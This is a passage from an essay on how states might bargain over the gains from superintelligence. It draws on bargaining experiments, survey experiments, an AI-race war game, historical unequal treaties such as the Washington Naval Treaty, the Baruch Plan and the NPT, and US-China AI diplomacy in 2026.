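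But the model gives a strange result if *L* counts only money. The prize is a thousand times larger than everything a state owns today, so the formula implies that a government with a weight of 0.5 would choose total ruin over 24% of the prize, which few governments would do. Economists fitted the rule to small windfalls, so it can't be expected to predict how leaders value their country's survival. The laboratory thresholds are probably much too high for a war that would kill millions.

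These experiments might understate how readily a side would refuse an unfair division that it could never reopen. A villager who accepts 20% of a year's income can still refuse the next offer, but a state that accepts 20% of the gains from superintelligence may never be able to refuse anything again. A government that understood this could reject a share that it would gladly have accepted as a single payment.

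## Surveys and war games

A player who refuses a bad offer in a laboratory game loses only a little money, but a president has to consider voters, who may punish a leader for accepting bad terms or for going to war over them. Political scientists study how voters react by running survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups of people different versions of the same story and compare their responses.

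### A dispute in the Arctic

Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, asked 2,500 American adults whether they approved or disapproved of how a president had handled a dispute with Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic. In some versions, the two countries agreed to divide the area, and the American share ranged from nothing to all of it in steps of 10%. In others, the talks failed, about 1,500 soldiers died on each side, and the winner took everything. Depending on the version, the Russian leader either called for negotiations involving the international community or threatened to enforce Russia's rights "on the battlefield".

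An even split was the most popular outcome, with 80% approving. Only 51% approved when the United States got 40% of the area, and 29% when it got nothing. Approval also fell, to 66%, as the American share rose above half. Among Democrats, 91% approved of an even split, but only 73% on average approved of larger American shares. Republicans approved of both about equally.

This pattern means that a president who cared only about approval should take some gambles but not others, depending on Russia's offer. Suppose Russia offers 40% of the area, which would bring 51% approval. The president should instead take a gamble with an 80% chance of getting half the area and a 20% chance of getting nothing, which gives the same share on average but expected approval of about 70%. If Russia offers half, though, the president should accept rather than toss a coin for the whole area, because the coin toss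 would bring expected approval of only about 48%. Fearon's bargaining model assumes that leaders don't like gambles of this kind. In the Arctic experiment, that assumption holds for a president offered a fair share but fails for one offered less.

A war is a gamble too, but it costs lives, and how voters judged it depended heavily on what the Russian leader had said:

| Outcome | Approval after moderate language | Approval after a threat |
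|---|---|---|
| Peaceful deal giving the US less than half | 38% | 32% |
| War that the US wins | 28% | 46% |
| War that the US loses | 24% | 18% |

If the Russian leader spoke moderately, the president never gained approval by going to war, even if victory was certain and the alternative was to give up the whole area. If the Russian leader made a threat, war could be more popular than accepting a peaceful offer of less than 40% of the area. When the offer was 30%, war was more popular only if the chance of victory was above 81%. A 40% chance was enough when the offer was 20%, and almost any chance was enough when the offer was lower.

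Dropping the threat thus did as much to remove the president's incentive for war as raising the offer from nothing to 40%. If voters reacted to AI in the same way, a leading state that avoided boasts and threats could get its rival to accept a much smaller share. But leaders also speak to their own voters, and language that pleases those voters may make a deal unacceptable abroad.

One way around this is to make concessions in private. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy was willing to remove American missiles from Turkey in return for the Soviets removing theirs from Cuba, but his administration told the Soviets that the deal was off if they mentioned it in public. Secrecy worked because both sides could soon see that the missiles were gone, but it would work much less well for a promise to share the gains from superintelligence for decades, since a future government could easily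 ignore a promise its voters had never heard of.

### How far to trust the Arctic result

In *War, Public Preferences, and Survey Experiments* (Wolford, McManus and colleagues, 2017), a symposium on the Arctic paper, Phil Arena objects that it is not new for a leader to prefer war to a small share when victory is likely. He is partly right. In Fearon's model, a state that has a 40% chance of winning, and would lose 20% of the prize's value by fighting, should also refuse any offer below 20%. But in that model, a state with a 10% chance of winning and the same losses from fighting should accept any offer, even one of nothing. In the survey, a president who had been threatened and then offered 10% of the area would do better by fighting, even if defeat was almost certain.

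That would be alarming for an AI race, because it suggests that voters could push even a hopelessly weak state into war. But it is also the least certain part of the result. Each of the 26 versions of the story had fewer than 100 readers, so the 18% approval after a lost war could easily be off by eight points in either direction. The evidence that the even split is popular is much stronger.

Arena also asks whether presidents could talk voters out of their attachment to half. He cites an experiment in which voters stopped punishing a president for backing down once he explained that circumstances had changed. Gottfried and Trager reply that the president in that experiment had received new intelligence and military experts agreed with him, so voters had more than his explanation to go on. An earlier experiment by Trager and Lynn Vavreck found that presidential rhetoric alone did not have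 this effect. This seems a good answer for a president who wants to accept a bad deal, but it is less relevant to whether leaders could persuade voters from the start that a division other than half was fair.

Roseanne McManus, another contributor to the symposium, accepts the finding on threats but doubts that their effect is as large outside the survey. Her research on American presidents' statements suggests that firm language often persuades adversaries to back down. In real life people hear more from their own leader than from foreign ones, and they forget much of what they hear. *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* (Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues, 2023) also found smaller effects in repeats of several well-known survey experiments that gave respondents more background detail, although telling them the situation was hypothetical made no substantial difference. The 18-point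 rise in approval of a successful war is therefore probably too high for a real crisis, where voters have much else to read.

All this evidence comes from Americans, who can vote their president out. It is much harder to say what a Chinese leader would lose by accepting a share the Chinese public thought unfair.

### Fair-minded people who become strong

Voters' anger may stop a government from accepting too small a share, but the stronger side needs some other reason to keep giving the other side its agreed share once power has shifted. Its leaders' belief in fairness might be reason enough.

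Kertzer and Rathbun (2015), in *Fair is Fair*, tested something close to this in a laboratory. They first asked participants to make nine choices about how many points they and a stranger would get. For example, a participant could choose 500 points each; 550 for themselves and 300 for the stranger; or 500 for themselves and 100 for the stranger. They called people "prosocial" if most of their choices favoured equal outcomes and "proself" if most favoured their own gain or their lead over the stranger. Few people were in between.

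The participants then bargained in pairs. One player made an offer, and the other accepted or refused it. The player making the offer was weaker in the first round. If the other player accepted, there was a 50% chance of another round, and from the second round on the player making the offer was stronger. That player was much like a rising state that needs its rival's patience only while it is weaker.

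In the first half of the experiment, while they were weak, prosocial players offered an average of 5.75 points and proself players offered 5.46. Once they were strong, prosocial players cut their offers by 3.6 points and proself players by 4.1, well over half in both cases. Prosocial players behaved better, but the difference was small and only just statistically significant.

This is evidence against relying on a leading state's conscience instead of an enforceable guarantee. A declining state that needed 39% of later prizes could not rely on a rival who offered half and then cut the offer by nearly two-thirds. Governments may keep their promises better than the players did, since most pairs played only one round together, while states deal with each other for decades and make their promises in public. But a state with superintelligence might not need other states' goodwill for long.

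Fair-mindedness made more difference in the player who received the offer. In the first round, when the recipient was the stronger player, the odds of a breakdown were about a third lower if the recipient was prosocial. People who care about fairness may therefore be easier to satisfy when they are in the stronger position, whereas in the ultimatum game a taste for equality appears mainly as a reason to refuse. In the second half of the experiment, however, prosocial players in a weak position were less willing than proself players to accept an offer. Kertzer and Rathbun conclude that prosocial people start to behave like selfish ones when their partners are consistently selfish. A leader that exploited its position early could thus make opponents of the states most inclined to cooperate.

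Kertzer and Rathbun also looked for the same behaviour in the diplomacy of the 1920s and 1930s. They regard Britain's Labour governments as generally prosocial, but describe one major exception. At a conference on German reparations in 1929, the finance minister, Philip Snowden, demanded a larger share of the payments that Germany could not suspend even in a currency crisis. France, a friendly country, was competing for the same money. The cabinet had told Snowden to consult it if he met resistance, and the prime minister rebuked him when he didn't. A government's views on fairness may therefore matter less than the temperament of its negotiator, especially when the dispute is over who gets the guaranteed part of the money.

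### Whose idea of fairness?

Gottfried and Trager chose a dispute in which neither country had a clear claim to the prize. A state that had built superintelligence would have a clear claim, so its citizens might not regard a half share as fair.

Powers, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *What's Fair in International Politics?*, surveyed a national sample of Americans and found that some stress equality when they think about fairness, while others stress equity, meaning that each side should benefit in proportion to what it contributes. The two groups want different foreign policies. Brutger and Rathbun (2020), in *Fair Play?*, found that both ideas affect Americans' support for trade. Trade is in one way a better comparison than the Arctic, because both countries can gain from it. People still cared about how those gains were divided.

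Two publics could thus both want a fair deal and still not agree on one. Suppose people in the leading country think it has earned 80% of the gains, while people in the rival country think half is fair. These shares add up to 130%, so any division will leave at least one public feeling cheated. More growth would not help, because both are thinking about percentages. This is another reason to agree on shares early, before either public can claim to have earned more.

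Asking each public to consider the other side's perspective may not help either. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States. They found signs in both countries, especially among Chinese respondents, of the security dilemma that Drexler hoped better defences would end. Considering the rival's perspective changed people's preferences, often in favour of escalation. Someone who imagines how frightened a rival must be may conclude that the rival is about to attack.

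### Do officials judge differently?

The evidence gives little reason to think that the people who negotiate treaties are calmer about unfair terms than voters are. *Seasoned policymakers drive the fairest bargain of all* (2014) reports bargaining experiments by David Victor and colleagues with people who had made real decisions in international affairs. These policymakers cared more about fairness than the general population did, and the most experienced cared most. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. He found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups, and that many of the differences in their attitudes arise because the groups are made up of different kinds of people.

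Governments also can't count on group discussion to correct individual mistakes. Teams in the ultimatum game were more willing than individuals to accept a low offer, but *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were just as prone as individuals to three errors that can make conflict more likely, including reactive devaluation (thinking less of an offer because an opponent made it) and taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. A cabinet that saw its country falling behind in AI could easily make both of these errors when a rival offered it a share.

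Leaders may also misjudge what their voters would accept. In six pairs of surveys between 2004 and 2022, Kertzer and colleagues compared the views of 11,581 Americans with what 4,381 foreign policy professionals thought the public believed. The professionals consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If they made the same mistake about AI, an American government might reject an agreement to share the gains because it wrongly expected a public backlash.

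### Playing the race

Survey respondents react to a decision that somebody else has already made, and they face no consequences for a wrong answer. In a war game, players make a series of decisions and must deal with the other players' responses. Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to advanced AI, typically has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China as well as technology firms, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The teams compete for the resources that progress depends on, such as researchers, data and computing power.

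The firms usually end up racing each other, and they stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it in private. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and the game's designers have grown more worried about this. These governments behave like Fearon's declining state, whereas Burdette and Demelash worried more about a state with a monopoly on AGI.

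The attacks don't necessarily achieve much. In the facilitators' experience, disruptions to the chip supply slow AI down without stopping it, and make the situation less stable. That fits the earlier doubts about whether sabotage could end a rival's programme, though a game's designers decide what sabotage can do in it. The players also make deals. For example, American firms and political leaders often clash over the use of AI in autonomous weapons, and settle by trading policies or resources. But those parties live under the same government, which can enforce their deals.

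The attacks are weak evidence about how often real governments would strike. The designers wanted to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and they built a game in which AI transforms the world. A player who accepts that premise already holds the belief that the RAND researchers thought most dangerous. Players who start a war also risk only losing the game, whereas a real government would risk its cities. But players answer to no voters and have no personal stake in their country's rank, so they may worry less than real leaders about falling behind.

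"Sometimes" is also hard to interpret without knowing what the players were offered. To find out whether sharing prevents attacks, designers would have to run the game many times with similar players and let the leader guarantee the others a share in only half of the runs. They could then vary the size of the share and how easily the leader could withdraw it. If the losing teams attacked just as often when they had a generous guarantee, that would suggest they did not believe the guarantee, or that they minded the leader's power rather than its wealth.

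## The historical record: unequal treaties and leaders who risked ruin

Unlike players in a war game, governments have to live with what they sign or refuse. Four agreements of the past century offered some states much less than others, and each time somebody called the terms unfair. They concerned battleships, atomic energy, nuclear weapons and deep-seabed minerals, and one of them never took effect. The aggrieved party's alternatives to accepting, and what happened next, are some evidence of how states react to unequal shares.

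### Sixty per cent of a navy

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building battleships, scrap some they already had, and limit their fleets to a fixed ratio. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed three months later, set the ratio of tonnage in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy were each allowed a third of Britain's tonnage.

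Japan's navy had wanted 70% of American tonnage and got 60%. The historian Sadao Asada explains in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, that Japanese planners had learned the American navy thought it needed a fleet at least one and a half times as large as theirs to cross the Pacific and win. At 60%, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as large, and at 70% only 1.43 times. No ratio could satisfy both navies, because one that made Japan feel safe would have left the American fleet too small for its war plan.

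The ratio alone could not have produced a deal, so the negotiators also agreed to freeze the fortifications on many Pacific islands and bases. An American fleet without forward bases would arrive weaker, so Japan could be fairly safe with fewer ships.

Japan's alternative was an arms race with a much richer country. Its navy minister and chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, knew this would be ruinous and called avoiding war with America through diplomacy "the essence of national defence". The Americans had also broken Japanese codes. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the intercepted cables confirmed press reports about what it would take for Japan to accept 60%. In Fearon's model, a state can gain by hiding the least it would accept, and Japan had lost that advantage.

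The delegation's chief naval expert, Katō Kanji (no relation), argued that a sovereign nation was entitled to parity, so 70% was already a concession, and he accused the United States of dictating an "unequal treaty". On the day Japan accepted, a witness saw him in tears, shouting that "war with America starts now".

The treaty saved Japan money but damaged naval officers' career prospects. The class that entered the naval academy in 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before, and three of the young officers involved in an assassination plot in 1932 came from the classes most affected. A deal can benefit a country as a whole and still give a group of its armed men good reason to hate it. Bargaining models that treat a state as one person leave out this kind of loss.

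Katō Tomosaburō had pushed the treaty through by overruling his subordinates, and he died in August 1923. By then Katō Kanji's allies on the naval staff had secured a new defence policy that named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy and called a clash inevitable "sooner or later".

The next big dispute came in 1930, when a conference in London extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan again demanded 70% of American tonnage. It got 69.75% overall and parity in submarines, but only 60% in heavy cruisers. The Americans did agree to build heavy cruisers slowly enough that Japan's actual ratio would stay above 70% for several years. Katō Kanji compared the offer to a pie crust with no filling.

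London is an imperfect test of whether Japan objected only to the size of its share. If so, 69.75% should have nearly solved the problem, but the naval staff cared most about heavy cruisers and submarines. Parity in submarines meant 52,700 tons each, when Japan wanted 78,000, and Katō complained that the shortage would impede the capture of the Philippines. But he also wrote to a colleague that the real issue was no longer naval power but "our national prestige and credibility". According to a telegram published by the U.S. Department of State, he also suggested exploring a political treaty covering the Pacific, so some kind of guarantee might have met part of his demand.

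Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted the compromise with the emperor's backing. A gunman shot him six weeks after he won final approval for the treaty, and he died of his wounds. Katō's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters from influential posts.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that Japan wanted to replace "the ratio system" with an agreement that was "just, fair and adequate". Secretary of State Hull (1934) replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. He accepted that every nation was entitled to equal security but denied that this required equal armaments, since nations have different defensive needs. His argument might have reassured a state that feared attack, but it did not address Japan's complaint about its rank. Japan's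 delegates walked out of the last naval conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

### Did the ratio lead to Pearl Harbor?

The treaty's collapse has several possible explanations besides the 60% ratio, so the ratio alone may not explain the Japanese attack of 1941. One explanation is economic. In the 1920s governments thought that cutting military spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they had found that spending borrowed money, even on warships, revived growth. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's collection, the historian Ernest May blames the wider failure of the 1920s settlements on their dependence on the North American economy, which collapsed in the Depression.

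Britain and the United States also did little to save the limits. They expected to win a naval race, and the *Los Angeles Times* responded to the walkout with "So now for a naval race!" Japan could also no longer count on the fortification freeze, which it had received in exchange for the lower ratio. After Japan seized Manchuria, US Secretary of State Henry Stimson warned in 1932 that Japan's breach of a related treaty might release the United States from the freeze, according to the Japanese archive JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*.

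Japanese resentment also had more than one source. Oh (2025) summarises research by Steven Ward and Rohan Mukherjee, who argue that a racial hierarchy among nations can push a rising power to defy the existing order, either by strengthening nationalists at home or by making the order's institutions seem closed and unfair. Japan's 1923 defence policy listed American discrimination against Japanese immigrants among the causes of conflict. The Japanese navy also stoked public anger. *Return to great power competition* traces its public relations campaign, which ran throughout the years of naval limits, at first through friendly journalists and later directly. Public anger at a treaty is weaker evidence of unfair terms if officers who want more ships have been encouraging it.

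The strongest reason to doubt the simple story is that Japan's army, which had no stake in the naval ratio, began the expansion in China that eventually brought the country into conflict with the United States. The ratio is a good explanation for why the navy wanted to end the limits, but a poor one for the invasion of Manchuria.

Among the other signatories, the size of a country's share did not predict which side it would take. Britain had been the world's leading naval power and accepted equality with the United States. France resented getting a third of Britain's tonnage but went to war in 1939 on Britain's side. Italy got the same tonnage as France and was pleased to be its equal, but went to war against both Britain and France.

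It is also unclear whether Japan would have been more peaceful without the treaty. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), an American naval view reproduced by Teaching American History, suggested that unlimited competition might have pushed Japan into an early war to justify what it had spent on ships. On the whole, the treaty seems to have served Japan reasonably well for about a decade and to have lost its domestic support while it was still useful.

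### Who disarms first

In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to put atomic energy under an international authority. The plan looked to Moscow like a way of preserving the American lead, partly because Stalin feared being outvoted and at least as much because of the order of the plan's steps. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account, calls the plan unacceptable both militarily and economically, given the American nuclear monopoly.

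According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, the United States would have reduced its arsenal in stages, each beginning only after the matching stage of international control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and negotiate controls afterwards. Under the American sequence, Soviet scientists would have had to submit to control while American bombs still existed. If the arrangement had broken down halfway, the United States would have had a stockpile and the Soviet Union an interrupted research programme. In a hypothetical plan with four stages and a 10% chance of a breakdown at each, the chance of a breakdown before the Americans gave up their last weapons would be 34%. Even if the plan had been completed, American scientists would have been the only ones who had ever built a bomb.

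The Soviet sequence had the same defect in reverse, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. This is a commitment problem, and changing each side's share could not have solved it.

Baruch's way of negotiating made things worse. Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that he treated the slightest suggestion of a change as an outrage and gave the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, three days to agree. The article also described his talk of "punishments" as unrealistic, because a nation willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse to be punished for it. On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had no practical value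 without Soviet consent, and the plan had failed within months.

A fairer plan might also have failed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew President Truman would not give up his. On this account, Soviet diplomats criticised the plan and offered a coherent alternative partly to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly. Their complaints of unfairness may have been accurate without being the reason Moscow rejected the plan.

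The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and it could see beforehand that the monopoly would end. The RAND researchers think this kind of situation is the most likely to tempt a state with AGI into a preventive attack. Some Americans argued for one, but Truman did not order it. This is the nearest precedent, and it is some evidence that a state in that position would hold back, although one case can't refute a claim about probabilities and the early American arsenal was small.

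### A bargain that nearly everyone accepted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is openly unequal. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to get them. In return they receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

India refused to join and has always called the treaty discriminatory. It also had a security motive, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, early enough to be one of the five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. India tested its own device in 1974 and several more in 1998. In 2008, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India, so it got much of what the treaty offers without accepting its restrictions. India's case shows that a state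 strong enough to refuse a bad deal can get better terms by waiting.

Few countries were in India's position. The treaty has 191 members, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*. Most of them either could not have built a bomb without unacceptable sacrifices, had a nuclear ally, or were glad that their neighbours had also promised not to build one. The last reason matters when comparing this bargain with a division of wealth, because a state that gives up nuclear weapons gains something if its equally weak rivals do the same, however unfair the great powers' privileges are.

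The membership figure overstates how well the treaty restrains states that badly want the bomb. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An agreement on AI that 190 governments accepted could fail in the same way if the few that stayed out were the ones able to build dangerous systems.

The members without nuclear weapons have had no way to enforce the promise to disarm. The nine nuclear states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The total is far below the Cold War peak of around 70,000, but the big reductions came from deals between Washington and Moscow, each of which could threaten the other. The last treaty limiting their arsenals expired in February 2026.

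The conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty every few years ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to their expired arms control treaty. The immediate dispute was between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme, rather than over the fairness of the treaty's bargain. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that single regional issues also deadlocked the 2015 and 2022 conferences. The older grievances also remain. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the three parts of the original bargain.

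No member has gone to war because the treaty was unfair. But in 2025 the United States and Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iran, a member that the treaty bars from having nuclear weapons. States that benefit from an unequal division may be more willing to fight over it than the states it disadvantages, partly because they have more military power.

### Revenue from the seabed

Governments wrote the rules for mining the deep seabed long before anyone could mine it at a profit, which is roughly what Bostrom recommends for superintelligence. The Law of the Sea convention of 1982 declared the minerals beneath international waters the common heritage of mankind and created an International Seabed Authority to manage them. Mining companies would pay the Authority, which would distribute the money, giving particular consideration to poor countries. The convention also limited production and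 required companies to sell their technology on fair terms to the Authority's own mining enterprise and to developing countries.

In this case, the rich countries complained. The United States refused to sign, objecting to the forced transfer of technology and to how little control it would have over the Authority's decisions. It had an alternative because a 1980 US law let American companies get mining licences from their own government. Poor countries had votes but no mining ships, so the Authority would have had nothing to distribute if every country able to mine had boycotted it.

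A 1994 agreement therefore rewrote the mining rules before the convention came into force. It kept the principle of sharing revenue but dropped the compulsory technology transfer and the production limits. It also guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the Authority's governing council and allowed small groups of states, including the main consumers of the minerals, to block decisions. Most rich countries then joined. The United States had obtained the changes it asked for, but it stayed outside because the Senate never gave its approval.

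In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining, and in January 2026 the American ocean agency, NOAA, merged the two stages of its permit process into one, according to S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary to explore and mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, about 1.4% of the nodule-rich zone between Hawaii and Mexico. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports that the company's application the year before covered 25,000. Conservation groups sued NOAA in September, and in November the company expected a permit decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

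The Authority has not yet finished its rules for mining, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), so there has been no mining revenue to share in the more than thirty years since the convention took effect.

The seabed regime is the most discouraging of the four cases for anyone who hopes to settle shares early. The promise was generous while nobody knew what it was worth, and it shrank when governments began to take the costs seriously. But the United States is not breaking a promise to share, because it never made one. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to get the strongest state to sign than of whether that state would keep its word afterwards.

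### What four cases can support

| Agreement | Who called it unfair | What they could do instead | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japanese naval officers | Race against a richer rival | Limits held until 1936; war in 1941 |
| Baruch Plan | Soviet Union | Build its own bomb | No agreement; an arms race without direct war |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | India and many members | Build bombs, if able | Wide membership; a few nuclear holdouts |
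| Seabed regime | United States and other rich states | Mine under their own laws | Terms rewritten; United States still outside |

The aggrieved party did not attack to wreck the agreement in any of these cases. It either built what it wanted for itself or stayed in the agreement and complained. That is reassuring only if the losers of an AI race would have the same choice. The Soviet Union could reject Baruch's terms because it expected to have its own bomb within a few years, and India could wait decades. A state that thought its rival was months from a decisive strategic advantage might not believe it had time to catch up.

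In three of the four cases, the terms reflected power more than anyone's idea of fairness, as Fearon's model predicts. India got nuclear trade and the United States got new seabed rules because both could do without the agreement, while poor countries lost the technology they had been promised. Japan is a partial exception because its navy continued to resent terms that were probably better than an arms race would have brought.

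Four cases can't show how much unfairness raises the risk of war. They are not a random sample, and even if they were, one war in four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 81%. The cases are famous partly because somebody complained, so an author who looks for resentment in them will find it whether or not it does any harm. A proper test would list agreements without regard to how they turned out, measure how unequal each one was, and then see which ones collapsed. Agreements whose losers accepted the outcome would count as much as the Washington treaty.

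Ernest May's foreword shows how people drew different lessons from the Washington conference as their worries changed. In the 1920s commentators cited it as proof that boldness could bring disarmament. By the late 1930s it had become an example of wishful thinking, and in the 1940s sceptics of the Baruch Plan cited it as evidence that treaties need strict enforcement. In the 1970s the scholar Hedley Bull argued that its limits on battleships had encouraged navies to develop submarines and aircraft carriers.

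### Japan chooses war

Some leaders have gone further than rejecting a treaty and have accepted a serious risk of national ruin. The clearest example is Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in 1941 even though they knew they would probably lose a long war.

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States responded by cutting off trade, including oil. Japan got most of its oil from America and had reserves for about two years at most. It could regain the supply only by making concessions that its leaders found intolerable, above all withdrawing from China. Japan's position worsened with each month of peace, because its oil reserves were shrinking while American shipyards built a fleet that it could not hope to match.

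Japan behaved much like the declining state in the bargaining model. Its leaders risked ruin in the hope that early victories and the capture of the Dutch East Indies' oil would persuade the Americans to settle. Katō Kanji had argued twenty years earlier that Japan could win only by forcing a decisive battle early, before American industry could reach its full strength.

Japanese leaders feared losing their empire and great-power status, which many of them described as the death of the nation, although the United States was not threatening to exterminate the Japanese. Grievance probably made the American terms harder to accept, because the army and navy had spent years telling the public that the Western powers meant to keep Japan down. But the oil embargo limited how long Japan could wait, and a better naval ratio would not have eased the fuel shortage. Late in 1941 both governments drafted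 temporary arrangements that would have restored some of the oil, and such a deal might have delayed the war even if the old resentments had remained.

### Castro, Putin and the end of the world

On 26 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis, Fidel Castro wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. Castro (1962), *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev*, describes an air strike as the most likely form of attack and an invasion as less likely. If the Americans did invade to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. In the translation published by the JFK Library, he says that such an invasion "would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever" and that, "however harsh and terrible the solution", there would be no other.

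Readers disagree about what Castro was asking for. The Wilson Center's archive, which holds Khrushchev (1962), *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*, describes his message as seeming to suggest a retaliatory strike. Others read it as a call to strike first once an invasion had begun, which fits its wording about not letting the Americans strike first. Either way, the request was conditional. A leader who expects to lose everything has little left to protect by holding back, and Castro thought his country was about to be conquered. He was not reacting to Cuba having too small a share of anything.

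On 28 October, Khrushchev replied to Castro that Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and that this would protect it from war. The promise addressed what Castro feared, but the superpowers had settled the matter without him. *Mikoyan's Talks*, a study of the Soviet-Cuban discussions that followed, describes a badly damaged alliance. Cuba was angry but could not reopen the deal, because Moscow controlled the missiles. The danger would have been much greater if Castro had controlled them.

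In a March 2018 documentary by the pro-Kremlin broadcaster Vladimir Solovyov, Vladimir Putin asked, "Why would we want a world where there's no Russia?" The remark is often quoted without its context. According to Meduza's *President Putin is not in favor of nuclear annihilation* (2018), he was explaining that Russia would use nuclear weapons only after its early warning system detected missiles heading for its territory. In that context, the remark is an ordinary statement of nuclear deterrence in unusually vivid language, although Defence Report (2018) interpreted it as a declaration that he was ready to destroy.

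It could also be a bluff. Once enemy missiles are on their way, retaliation can't save the country, so a leader who secretly meant to do nothing would have good reason to say the same thing. Ukraine has since struck Russian territory with Western-supplied missiles, and Meduza's *They wanted to provoke us* (2025) reports Putin saying in May 2025 that there had been no need to respond with nuclear weapons. This fits the condition he set in 2018, but it doesn't show what he would do if the condition were met, which nobody can safely test.

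The problem is that the leader decides when such conditions apply. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Talks about Being a Villain, Annexing Crimea and Trusting Women* (2018), Putin said in the same documentary, when discussing the annexation of Crimea, that he sometimes thought someone had deliberately pushed Russia to the edge, where it had to act as it did. Leaders often describe a choice as a necessity, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. A government that fell far behind in AI might describe its lost rank as the end of the nation, and might even believe it. Its rivals would then have to work out whether it wanted a larger share, needed a guarantee of survival, or was exaggerating to get a better offer, even though it would say much the same thing in each case.

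Leaders who speak of ruin are also easier to remember than leaders who give way. Between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union lost its allies in Eastern Europe, then its republics, and finally dissolved. Its leaders had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but they did not use them or start a war with the West to prevent any of this.

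## Access to advanced AI and the bargaining of governments in 2026

No government has yet had to choose between a poor share of superintelligence and a war to prevent it, but the conduct of the United States and China in 2026 is some evidence of how nuclear-armed rivals treat each other when one claims a clear lead. The two countries began to bargain over AI in public, while the United States tightened its limits on the chips China can buy or rent. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

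### How large a lead?

After the September meeting, Trump said that the United States led China in AI by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

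These claims come from interested parties. A president may exaggerate a lead to please voters, or understate it to justify more spending. The two figures also measure different things. A country can be many years behind in making chips but only a year behind in AI, because it can buy or rent foreign chips and use its own more efficiently. Bessent described some Chinese models as "dangerous" and said attackers were already using them, so he must think they are capable enough to do harm.

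How much a one-year lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. In Bostrom's example, a project takes 12 months to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, so a project with a one-year lead would finish just as its rival reached human level. If the same progress took ten years, the rival would be only a tenth of the way behind. Trump seems to believe something closer to the 12-month case. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins." He also described the United States and China as the only leading players, which would mean that every other country has already lost.

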